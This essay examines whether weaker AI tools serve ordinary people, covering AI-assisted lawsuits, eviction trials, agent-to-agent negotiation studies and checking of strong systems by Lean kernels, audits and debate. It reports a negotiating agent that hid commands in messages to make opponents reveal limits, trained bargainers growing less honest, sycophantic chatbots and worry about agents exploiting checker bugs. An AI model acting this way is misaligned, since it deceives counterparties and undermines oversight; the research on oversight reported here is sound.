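The table covers only cases that ended within 180 days of filing. Shah and Levy chose a fixed limit so that recent cases had as much time to finish as older ones. But before AI, only about a third of self-represented cases ended that quickly, and a plaintiff who won after two years would not appear in the table.

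### How far to trust the AI detector

Shah and Levy also drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through an AI-text detector made by Pangram Labs. The detector estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each segment of a document, then combines the results. Shah and Levy counted every complaint to which it gave a probability above zero. The share of complaints counted rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% by early 2026.

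Detectors can mistake human writing for AI writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram's was the only detector they tested that could limit such mistakes to 0.5% of human texts and still catch AI text reliably. Their samples were reviews, blog posts, news articles, novels and résumés, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Legal documents are full of stock phrases that might confuse a detector, but Pangram's flagged only one of Shah and Levy's 800 older complaints, from 2019 to 2022. False alarms therefore probably account for no more than one or two of the 36 complaints it flagged in 2026.

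It is harder to know how much AI text the detector missed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could not estimate this for university applicants because nobody knew which of them had used AI, and the same is true of litigants. Detectors also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified 108 of 500 articles as human-written after Pangram, another detector, had labelled them all AI-written. Detectors also cannot identify a plaintiff who asks a chatbot for advice but writes the complaint alone.

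The 18% is a share of all the complaints sampled, including those written by lawyers, so it doesn't show how many self-represented people use AI. The sample probably underrepresents people without lawyers, because the archive depends on uploads from users who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. Because the sample has only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for early 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The increase is still much too large to be the result of detector error.

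### Why stable results don't settle the question

AI may have helped people win even though the settlement rate rose only slightly, because the people who sued in 2025 were not the same as those who sued in 2019. Suppose that 100 people used to sue and 20 of them settled, and that now 180 people sue and 41 settle, which is roughly what happened in the federal courts. If AI made no difference to the original 100, then 21 of the 80 newcomers settled, a slightly better rate than before. The totals would be the same if AI raised the number of settlements in the original group to 30 and only 11 newcomers settled, which would suggest that the newcomers' cases were much weaker.

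Even if AI doesn't improve anyone's chances of winning, more people may be getting something from the other side. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, though the court data don't show what they were worth. In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide a delayed application. One widely shared guide recommended having Microsoft's Copilot write the first draft and paying a lawyer $150 to review it. If the agency then decides the application, the applicant gets what they sued for without a judgement in their favour, so the case may not count as a win.

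AI may not have caused all of the increase, but economic trouble is unlikely to be the main explanation. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and that self-represented filings grew during the Great Recession. That growth was about 13% over six years, whereas the number of cases in 2025 was 79% above its earlier average.

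*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. It covered civil rights cases and a mix of claims under other federal statutes, and its main comparison excluded complaints on standard court forms. The paper identified AI-looking complaints by their similar sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and use of words that AI overuses. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also had these features. After adjusting for this, the paper estimated that 13.9% of the later complaints showed signs of AI drafting.

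The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the others. But courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0%. Among cases with a clear judgement for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the rest. Only 47 flagged cases ended in such a judgement, so 6.4% is three wins, and the difference could easily be chance.

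Cohen-Sasson suggests three reasons for the higher dismissal rate. AI may add citations without the specific facts a judge needs, easier drafting may bring in weaker cases, and chatbots may encourage people by agreeing with them. His data can't separate these explanations. Part of the gap may also come from timing. AI use rose quickly, so the flagged complaints are probably more recent on average, and recent cases are among the finished ones only if they ended quickly, often through an early dismissal. The measure also detects people who paste in a chatbot's text unchanged more reliably than people who rewrite it carefully.

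The new litigants seem to be less experienced. In 79.4% of the flagged cases, the plaintiff's name had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. But the new litigants are not mainly the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, and plaintiffs who filed flagged complaints were not significantly more likely than others to have one.

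### What a lawsuit needs besides documents

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for three months' unpaid rent, and the tenant says the landlord never repaired the heating. The tenant has to file an answer before the deadline, on the right form and in the right court. They need evidence, such as photographs, receipts and messages, and may have to demand records from the landlord. If the landlord's lawyer asks the judge to reject the repair defence, the tenant must respond in time. The lawyer may also offer to drop the debt if the tenant leaves within a month, and the tenant has to decide whether a judge is likely to give them more.

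A chatbot that writes a good answer helps with only the first of these steps, and fluent drafting can cause trouble later. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he believes she wrote with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

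AI can help with later steps too. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager who is suing several universities over his son's rejected applications, told Law360 that he uses it to find errors in his opponents' filings. He partly defeated a request to dismiss one of the suits. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that some plaintiffs or small law firms have won cases with AI, including a retaliation suit that ended in a $27.5 million verdict. These examples show that success is possible, but people who win are more likely to make the news.

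More drafting also means more for judges to read. By mid-2025, an average self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries (both sides' filings and the court's orders) in its first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before AI. Cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides file more without settling more disputes. The number of federal judges is nearly fixed, and current guidance doesn't let them draft opinions with AI, so a good argument could get less attention if this continues.

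### Getting tenants to respond

State courts handle over 90% of US civil cases, and many people lose there without making any argument. If a tenant never answers an eviction suit, the landlord can win by default judgement. According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, more than half of tenants in Los Angeles County eviction cases filed no answer in 2023, and about a third of cases ended in default. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants.

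A randomised trial in Los Angeles is testing whether simpler procedures would change this. Bernal and Caspi (2026) registered the trial, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, on 31 March 2026, with a planned sample of 20,000 cases. The last digit of the case number determines which of ten groups a tenant is in. Some tenants get the court's current notice and others get a redesigned one, which may include a link to the case documents or to a tool for filing an answer online. Half of the tenants also get text message reminders.

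The main outcomes are whether the tenant files an answer, whether the case ends in default or dismissal, whether the tenant finds a lawyer, and whether the court issues the order that lets officers remove the tenant. About 40% of tenants file an answer under the current notice, and the trial is large enough to detect an increase of about 3 percentage points from the new notice or 2 points from the text messages. Bernal and Caspi planned to send the notices from April to September 2026 and finish the study at the end of 2027. The trial's registry entry has no results.

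The plain notices and text message reminders don't depend on a language model. Stanford's researchers are separately piloting AI tools, including one that helps court staff spot legal errors before a default judgement takes effect. If the notices and reminders greatly reduced defaults, confusing procedures would be a bigger obstacle for many tenants than chatbot quality.

An earlier trial suggests that this could work. *The Problem of Default, Part I* (Greiner and Matthews, 2015) reports on letters sent to people whom creditors were suing in Boston. Two different mailings each roughly doubled the share who took part in their cases. But people who take part can still lose, and a tenant who files an answer still has to face the landlord's lawyer.

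### What a human lawyer adds

Researchers have also randomised access to lawyers. In a New York trial in 1993 and 1994, 22% of low-income tenants with lawyers had final judgements against them, compared with 51% of those without (*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*). In a trial at a Massachusetts district court, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with one-third of those who received only limited legal help (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013, *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*). The difference therefore came from what lawyers did beyond that limited help, but the trial had only 129 tenants.

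The same researchers ran a second trial, with 184 tenants, in a Massachusetts housing court. Tenants with full representation were no more likely to keep their homes than tenants offered a lawyer only for the day of the hearing, even though the full-representation lawyers spent about ten more hours on each case. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* offers two possible reasons. The first is that a court employee led a forceful mediation session in most cases, which may have left lawyers less room to influence the result. The second is that these lawyers avoided confrontation, while those in the district court had put more pressure on landlords.

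*Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) is probably the most informative trial for AI, because it shows how much a lawyer's effect depends on resources outside the courtroom. It compared 307 tenants in Memphis who were offered lawyers by lottery with 833 others. Having a lawyer reduced the share of tenants with an eviction judgement after 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%. At first, the lawyers could help tenants get money from an emergency programme that paid overdue rent. After the programme closed, the reduction was only 8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

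Tennessee law gives tenants who owe rent few defences. In Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), a podcast interview about the trial, Caspi says the lawyers first asked for a postponement, which gave tenants time to bargain or apply for aid. Other studies that Caspi and Rafkin cite found that rental aid alone had little effect on evictions. The best results came when someone could get the money and persuade the landlord to drop the case in return.

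### What a stronger model could supply

None of these trials compared different AI models, so we can only infer how capable a model needs to be by comparing the steps of a lawsuit. A small model, or even a text message, can remind a tenant of a deadline. If the small model has the court's current forms and rules, it can also help the tenant write an answer to the lawsuit. No model can photograph a broken heater or pay the overdue rent, although a small one could help fill in an application for aid.

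A stronger model is most likely to help when the opponent does something that needs a specific reply. For example, a tenant might use one to catch the landlord's lawyer misreading a precedent, or to find one useful email among thousands of pages of records. The tenant doesn't necessarily need a model as good as the landlord's, because a judge can recognise a valid point even if the other side's reply is better written, although a judge with too little time is more likely to miss it.

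Advising a tenant on settlement is harder because good advice depends on what similar tenants have received in that court and how much the landlord will concede, and much of this information is private. A local lawyer may know it from experience, but a frontier model without it would have to guess. If chatbots also tend to agree with their users, a tenant might turn down a fair offer because the model was too optimistic about their case.

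The federal outcome data cover cases filed up to mid-2025, so they can't show how the much more capable models of late 2026 might affect a litigant's case. Until someone tests those models in real cases, a legal-aid office with few lawyers would do best to use a cheap tool to get every tenant's answer filed on time, and save its lawyers for hearings and negotiations.

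## What does a weaker agent lose in a negotiation?

Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to negotiate next year's rent with a letting company's agent. Every dollar the company gains is a dollar the tenant loses, and there is no judge to pick out a good point that the tenant's agent made badly. Few civic tasks are so clearly adversarial. Researchers can also measure the result easily by comparing prices, without using the Elo formula to calculate chances of winning.

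### Opus against Haiku

The best evidence involving real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment run in December 2025. Anthropic gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office $100 each. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting their owners. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

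Anthropic ran four such markets at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Many items sold in more than one market, so the researchers could compare what different agents got for the same item.

On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought one for $2.45 less. The weaker agent, Haiku, therefore cost its owner about 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. A few expensive items raised that average, and the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

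Some of the price difference may not come from haggling. The agents chose whom to trade with, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities. That would still benefit Opus's owner, but it wouldn't help a tenant negotiating with a single landlord. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth having.

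### Losses that people don't notice

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, which makes them weaker evidence of fairness. But people with Opus also weren't significantly more satisfied with their deals than people with Haiku.

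Participants also ranked the sets of deals they got in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. These participants could compare both sets of results, but a tenant whose agent negotiates the rent sees only one and can't know what a better agent would have got.

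If people don't notice the loss, they won't complain or switch to another agent. A charity that offers a negotiating tool therefore can't judge the tool by user satisfaction. It would have to compare the prices its users get with what similar people pay, or have several models negotiate the same test cases.

### Why weak sellers lost more than weak buyers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with GPT-4o. The main comparison used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. All four are far behind today's models. The table shows how each weak model did against DeepSeek-R1, compared with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself.

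| Weak model | As buyer, paid | As seller, received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

The sellers' losses are even larger as a share of profit, because the goods cost them the same whatever the sale price. The buyers' figures are based on average payments, which depend mostly on property because one house costs more than hundreds of phones. If every product counts equally, the study's discounts imply that weak buyers paid about 1% to 3% more.

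The seller's model also affected the discount more than the buyer's across the wider set of models. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

A likely reason is that the retail price limits how much a weak buyer can lose. DeepSeek-R1 gave a copy of itself an average discount of 6.1%, so a buyer that paid the retail price without haggling would have paid only about 6.5% more. A weak seller can give away everything between the retail price and the wholesale cost, and sometimes more. In Project Deal, where the goods were second-hand and had no agreed retail price, weak buyers and weak sellers lost about the same amount. A tenant whose landlord advertises a rent is therefore in a safer position than someone selling a used car to a dealer.

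### Agents that break their own budgets

Besides getting a worse price, a weaker agent may agree to pay more than its user's budget. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B did this in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, although both were instructed to refuse such deals. This never happened when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the people most at risk were those with the least money.

Capability doesn't fully explain these failures. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, exceeded its budget in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 2.7% for o3, one of the best hagglers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), frontier models acting as sellers went below their own costs in up to 38.3% of negotiations, while a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task never did.

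When the budget was 20% above the retail price, some buyers made a different mistake and paid more than the retail price, often because the seller asked what they could afford and they answered. Ordinary software can prevent both kinds of mistake by blocking any offer above a fixed limit. Giving the agent a limit below what the user could pay also helps, but the user may then miss an acceptable deal.

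### Creating value and dividing it

Many negotiations involve more than a price. A tenant who offers to stay for two years may save the landlord the cost of finding somebody new, and the two can share the saving. They cooperate to create this gain, even though they compete over how to divide it.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured the two separately in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. The agents had to agree on an order quantity, which determined their joint profit, and a total payment from the retailer, which determined how they split that profit. The paper tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the table, each model bargains against a copy of itself.

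| Models | Share of possible joint profit | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Joint profit levels off from the middle group up. That group, which includes a model that can run on a single server card, is within three points of the top group, and neither has much room to improve. Almost all the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two of the nine models that don't reason step by step before answering.

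GPT-4o-mini almost never broke a budget in the consumer study, so its failures here probably come from the arithmetic. Comparing a price with a limit is easy, but a retailer that doesn't know how much it will sell has to work out an expected profit. By the same logic, a weak agent that reliably stays under a rent cap may still accept a lease whose fees and yearly increases make it unaffordable.

Dividing the profit is different, because a better model for one side can make the other side worse off. When GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, the seller kept 62% of the profit and the buyer got 38%. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced the seller, the seller's share fell to 48%. When it replaced the buyer instead, the buyer's share fell to 35%. The weaker model again lost more as a seller than as a buyer, even though the buyer had the private information in this study, so private information can't be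 the whole explanation.

When two models come from different companies, the more capable one doesn't always get the larger share. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model in the study, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the other two flagships. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 13 models. The frontier models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the gain they obtained. A charity choosing a model to bargain for it should therefore test the model on bargaining instead of relying on a general ranking.

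Patience mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each would lose with every round of delay. In matches between flagship models from different companies, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 81% of the profit, while an impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 46%. A tenant who has to move by Friday is in a weak position whatever model they use, but unlike the agents in the experiment, they can hide their deadline.

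### What else predicts success

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over a chair, a lease and a job. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so none of the differences between them came from the model.

Agents with friendly instructions made more deals than assertive agents but got less from each one. The overall winner owed its success mainly to preparation. Before negotiating, it worked through its own goals, the value of each term, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities, and it took steps to keep this analysis secret. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed.

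Another agent claimed more value than any other by hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal what they would accept. Opponents rated it among the worst agents to deal with, so it didn't win the overall prize, but a company that expects to deal with each customer only once may not care about its rating. The safest defence is to keep the real limit in ordinary software that approves or rejects each offer, because a tenant's agent can't reveal a maximum rent it was never given.

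In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they started with higher asking prices. The two results are compatible, since the employees gave a general preference in a short interview, whereas the competitors spent days refining and testing detailed instructions. With only 69 people, Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect.

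Help with preparation seems to benefit weak models most. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from business-school courses, with and without a planning aid that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set a goal for each round. In cases with several terms to settle, ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th place to 7th when all the models had the aid, while the best models gained little. In cases where price was the only issue, GPT-5 was clearly ahead without the aid and remained strong with it, though its margin was smaller.

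### Training a small model to bargain

A small model can also learn to bargain through practice, because software can score every deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Before training, the model opened at $50 for a product listed at $70, then went straight to its $56 limit when the seller resisted. After training, it opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

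Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained model obtained 41% of the available gain, GPT-5.4 obtained 18%, and the untrained Qwen obtained 4%. However, the trained model reached a deal in only 75% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. The larger gain may be worth the extra failed deals for somebody buying a lamp, who can go to another shop, but not for somebody who needs a flat.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), Google's open model Gemma 4 12B scored 0.525 as a seller without any special training, slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504). Training raised its score to 0.601. A smaller trained version, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, did about as well as the two frontier models and fits on one 48-gigabyte GPU.

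This is strong evidence against the view that only a frontier model can bargain well, but it comes from a single kind of negotiation. The seller always made the first offer, which may explain much of the result. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that opening offers largely determine the final terms between AI agents. Tabacof and Joglekar didn't test a simple script that makes one high offer and waits, so nobody knows how much of the score depends on having a language model.

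A trained agent may also do worse against opponents it hasn't practised on. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest models, which trained only against GPT models, did much better against a new GPT buyer than against a Claude buyer. A letting company could therefore weaken a tenants' tool by changing its own model.

The company can also train its agent. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When both the buyer and the seller had been trained, the results favoured the seller, and the two sides together gained less than untrained agents had. Equal access to training may therefore still leave buyers worse off.

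### What a 2% loss costs a household

As a rough illustration, suppose a household uses a weak agent to negotiate its rent, insurance and car purchases, and pays 2% more for each. The amounts in the table are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and the household replaces its car every six years.

| Item | Price with an equal agent | Extra cost at 2% | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $21,600 a year | $432 | $432 |
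| Insurance | $3,000 a year | $60 | $60 |
| Car | $30,000 every six years | $600 | $100 |
| Total | | | $592 |

The household loses an average of nearly $600 a year, and $1,092 in a year when it buys a car. If it lost 1.1%, as the best weak buyer in the consumer study did, the average would be about $330. At the 12% loss from Project Deal, the average would be more than $3,500, but that is probably far too high for goods whose market price is easy to look up. Even the lower figures would justify renting a stronger model for a few conversations a year.

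For the tenant, this is $36 a month, which is easy to overlook. A company that lets 1,000 such flats would gain $432,000 a year from the same 2%, so it has a much stronger reason than any single tenant to invest in a better agent.

### Avoiding the contest

The experiments probably exaggerate how much an agent's skill matters in ordinary life, because many leave out the option of going elsewhere. A tenant with an offer for a similar flat nearby can more easily resist a rent increase, and even a small model can find such offers. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that widely available consumer agents could counteract manipulative selling by comparing prices, flagging deceptive ones and negotiating for their users. Comparison works well for insurance, since a household usually chooses between quotes instead of haggling over one.

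Comparison shopping by an AI assistant can leave some consumers worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a sales platform that offers only some of the products on the market, while an AI assistant can search them all. In several versions of the model, consumers as a group gain at the platform's expense, but in another the platform gains and consumers lose. Even in a version where both the platform and consumers as a group gain, some consumers are worse off.

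Fixed prices leave nothing to negotiate. If a landlord must charge every new tenant the advertised rent, the quality of the tenant's agent makes no difference. But the landlord may then advertise a higher rent than it would have accepted from a tenant with a strong agent, so those tenants could lose while tenants with weak agents gain.

Collective bargaining is still a contest, but a more equal one. Two hundred tenants who each stand to lose $432 a year together have $86,400 a year at stake, enough to pay for a frontier model and a professional negotiator. They are also much harder to replace than a single tenant, which probably matters more than the model.

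Disclosure rules could also help, for example by making landlords publish the rents that tenants in similar flats pay. Tenants would then notice when their agent had done badly, and could use the published rents in their opening offer. Information about the other side's priorities seems less useful, because Cosentino and colleagues found that agents understood it but didn't reliably get better terms with it. A published rent is easier to use, because ordinary software can compare it with the landlord's offer.

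*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals for making the agents themselves more equal. One is to guarantee everybody a basic agent, and the other is to let agents deal only with others of similar capability. The second would be hard to enforce because agents built on the same model can be very unequal, as they were in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. A regulator would have to test how well each company's agent bargains, and test it again whenever the company changed the agent's instructions.

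## Can a weaker tool check the work of a stronger one?

Many results are easy to check once somebody has produced them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 and 97 are right. Overseers who can check an institution's decisions this easily don't need a model as capable as the institution's. Not every result can be checked this way, though. A tenant can't tell from an agreed rent whether a better agent would have negotiated a lower one.

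### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went unproved until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had made with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. Yet the next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

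Lean is a computer language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. This doesn't require understanding why a step is there or where the proof is heading, just as someone who knows only how the pieces move can spot an illegal move by a chess grandmaster. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians without such a tool check and recheck their work by hand, because a tiny error can invalidate the whole proof.

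Independently written programs can check Lean proofs. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged a series of checks on the day of the release. One such program, nanoda, accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped write the proof. The results came from ordinary programs; if Claude had been judging the proof, this would have been a serious conflict of interest. Dozens of other people also compiled the proof themselves, and the same file passed.

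A checker can be far less intelligent than the system it checks, but it must not have bugs that the system can exploit. Even a simple checker can have bugs, and a capable opponent is more likely to find them. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people soon discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, and there are now 36. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.

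No program can confirm that the theorem is the one people meant. A flawless proof of a slightly different statement would have been worthless, so somebody has to read the statement, which is about twenty lines long. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Alpöge's release also covers a wider family of functions, and two of the lines about them need a "greater than" sign, because "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false.

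Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof came out, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and two separate tools confirmed that it was the one Alpöge proved.

Anthropic has warned that models may one day write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, which would make it hard to tell whether the models were doing what people intended. The Riemann proof was just as unreadable, but everyone had agreed in advance on what it had to prove. Most software and many decisions by public bodies and companies have no agreed statement of what they must achieve.

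### Recomputing a benefit award

Some official decisions are nearly as easy to check as a proof. Suppose a benefit pays a household $900 a month, minus 30% of any earnings above $200. A household that earns $1,000 should get

900 − 0.3 × (1,000 − 200) = $660.

If the award letter says $600, the agency has probably deducted 30% of all the household's earnings, and the household is losing $720 a year. The agency may have used a frontier model to write the letter, but a spreadsheet is enough to show that the amount is wrong.

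Real benefit rules are much longer than this, but ordinary software can handle their length. A small model can copy the figures from payslips and letters into a form, and the claimant can confirm them. Somebody who knows the law still has to check that the software applies the right rule. A mistake in the rule would affect every award the tool checks, so a charity should first try the tool on a few dozen awards that an adviser has worked out by hand.

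Recomputing an award doesn't reveal mistakes in the file. If a caseworker typed $1,000 when the payslip said $800, the household should get $720, but the agency and the spreadsheet will both calculate $660. Only someone who looks at the payslip will notice the error. Arithmetic also doesn't help when a rule requires judgement, such as a rule that claimants who miss an appointment keep the benefit only if they had "good cause". A simple tool can check whether the agency gave a reason and had the claimant's evidence on file, but not whether the reason was a good one.

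### How many files an auditor needs

An overseer can learn a lot without recomputing every award. If a share *e* of an agency's decisions is wrong, a file chosen at random is right with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* such files are all right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

When 2% of decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 150 files has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The agency's intelligence doesn't affect this number, and neither does its size, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. The table shows how many files an auditor needs to check for the same chance, and how long the work takes at 20 minutes a file.

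| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 20 |
| 2% | 149 | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

A few volunteers can catch a common error but will probably miss a rare one. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and one of them is corrupt, a sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including it, so a tip from an employee would be far more useful.

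Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If a newspaper checks 150 files and finds three wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be from 0.4% to nearly 6%. The newspaper can report that the agency makes mistakes, but it should be careful about estimating how many people they affect.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor's tool detects only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in 150 files falls from 95% to 78%, and it takes 299 files to get back to 95%. A weaker tool can make up for its misses by checking more files if those misses are random. But a tool that always misreads pension income will miss errors about pensions however many files it checks. Running a second tool from a different developer may reveal such a consistent failure, for the same reason that Lean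 users run several checkers. An adviser who works through a few files by hand may also find it.

### When a judge has to weigh arguments

An overseer can't use a spreadsheet to determine whether a caseworker was right to doubt a doctor's letter. An overseer without medical knowledge might ask a stronger model, but then has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and one proposed solution is to have two strong models debate in front of a weaker judge.

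Early results were promising. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. After a debate, human judges got 88% of the questions right and weaker models 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any help. Relying on a single adviser was riskier than hearing a debate. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges believed stronger advisers more often and so made more mistakes.

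In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks. They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. In that setting, debate had no consistent advantage over a single adviser. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model chose the wrong answer, but worse when it chose the right one.

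In real oversight, the judge usually knows what the stronger system has concluded and expects it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects people. In the first study, 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that it was right on three out of four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion.

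| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 55% |
| Participants after talking to the model | 69% |
| Participants who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants would have done slightly better by always believing the model. The four-point difference between the two groups could be chance. But those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones an overseer cares about most. Across both groups, people gave the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, and in 20 of those 72 the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In many of the other 52, people succeeded by asking questions until the model contradicted itself. That may not work on a stronger model that makes its mistakes consistently.

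The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of points to look into. Those with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it 74%. Ten other people who used the web without AI help also averaged 73%.

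Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The later participants earned $15 for every right answer, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain this. They may have found support for some of the answer's details and taken it as support for the conclusion. A volunteer who reads an agency's decision before opening the file could make the same mistake.

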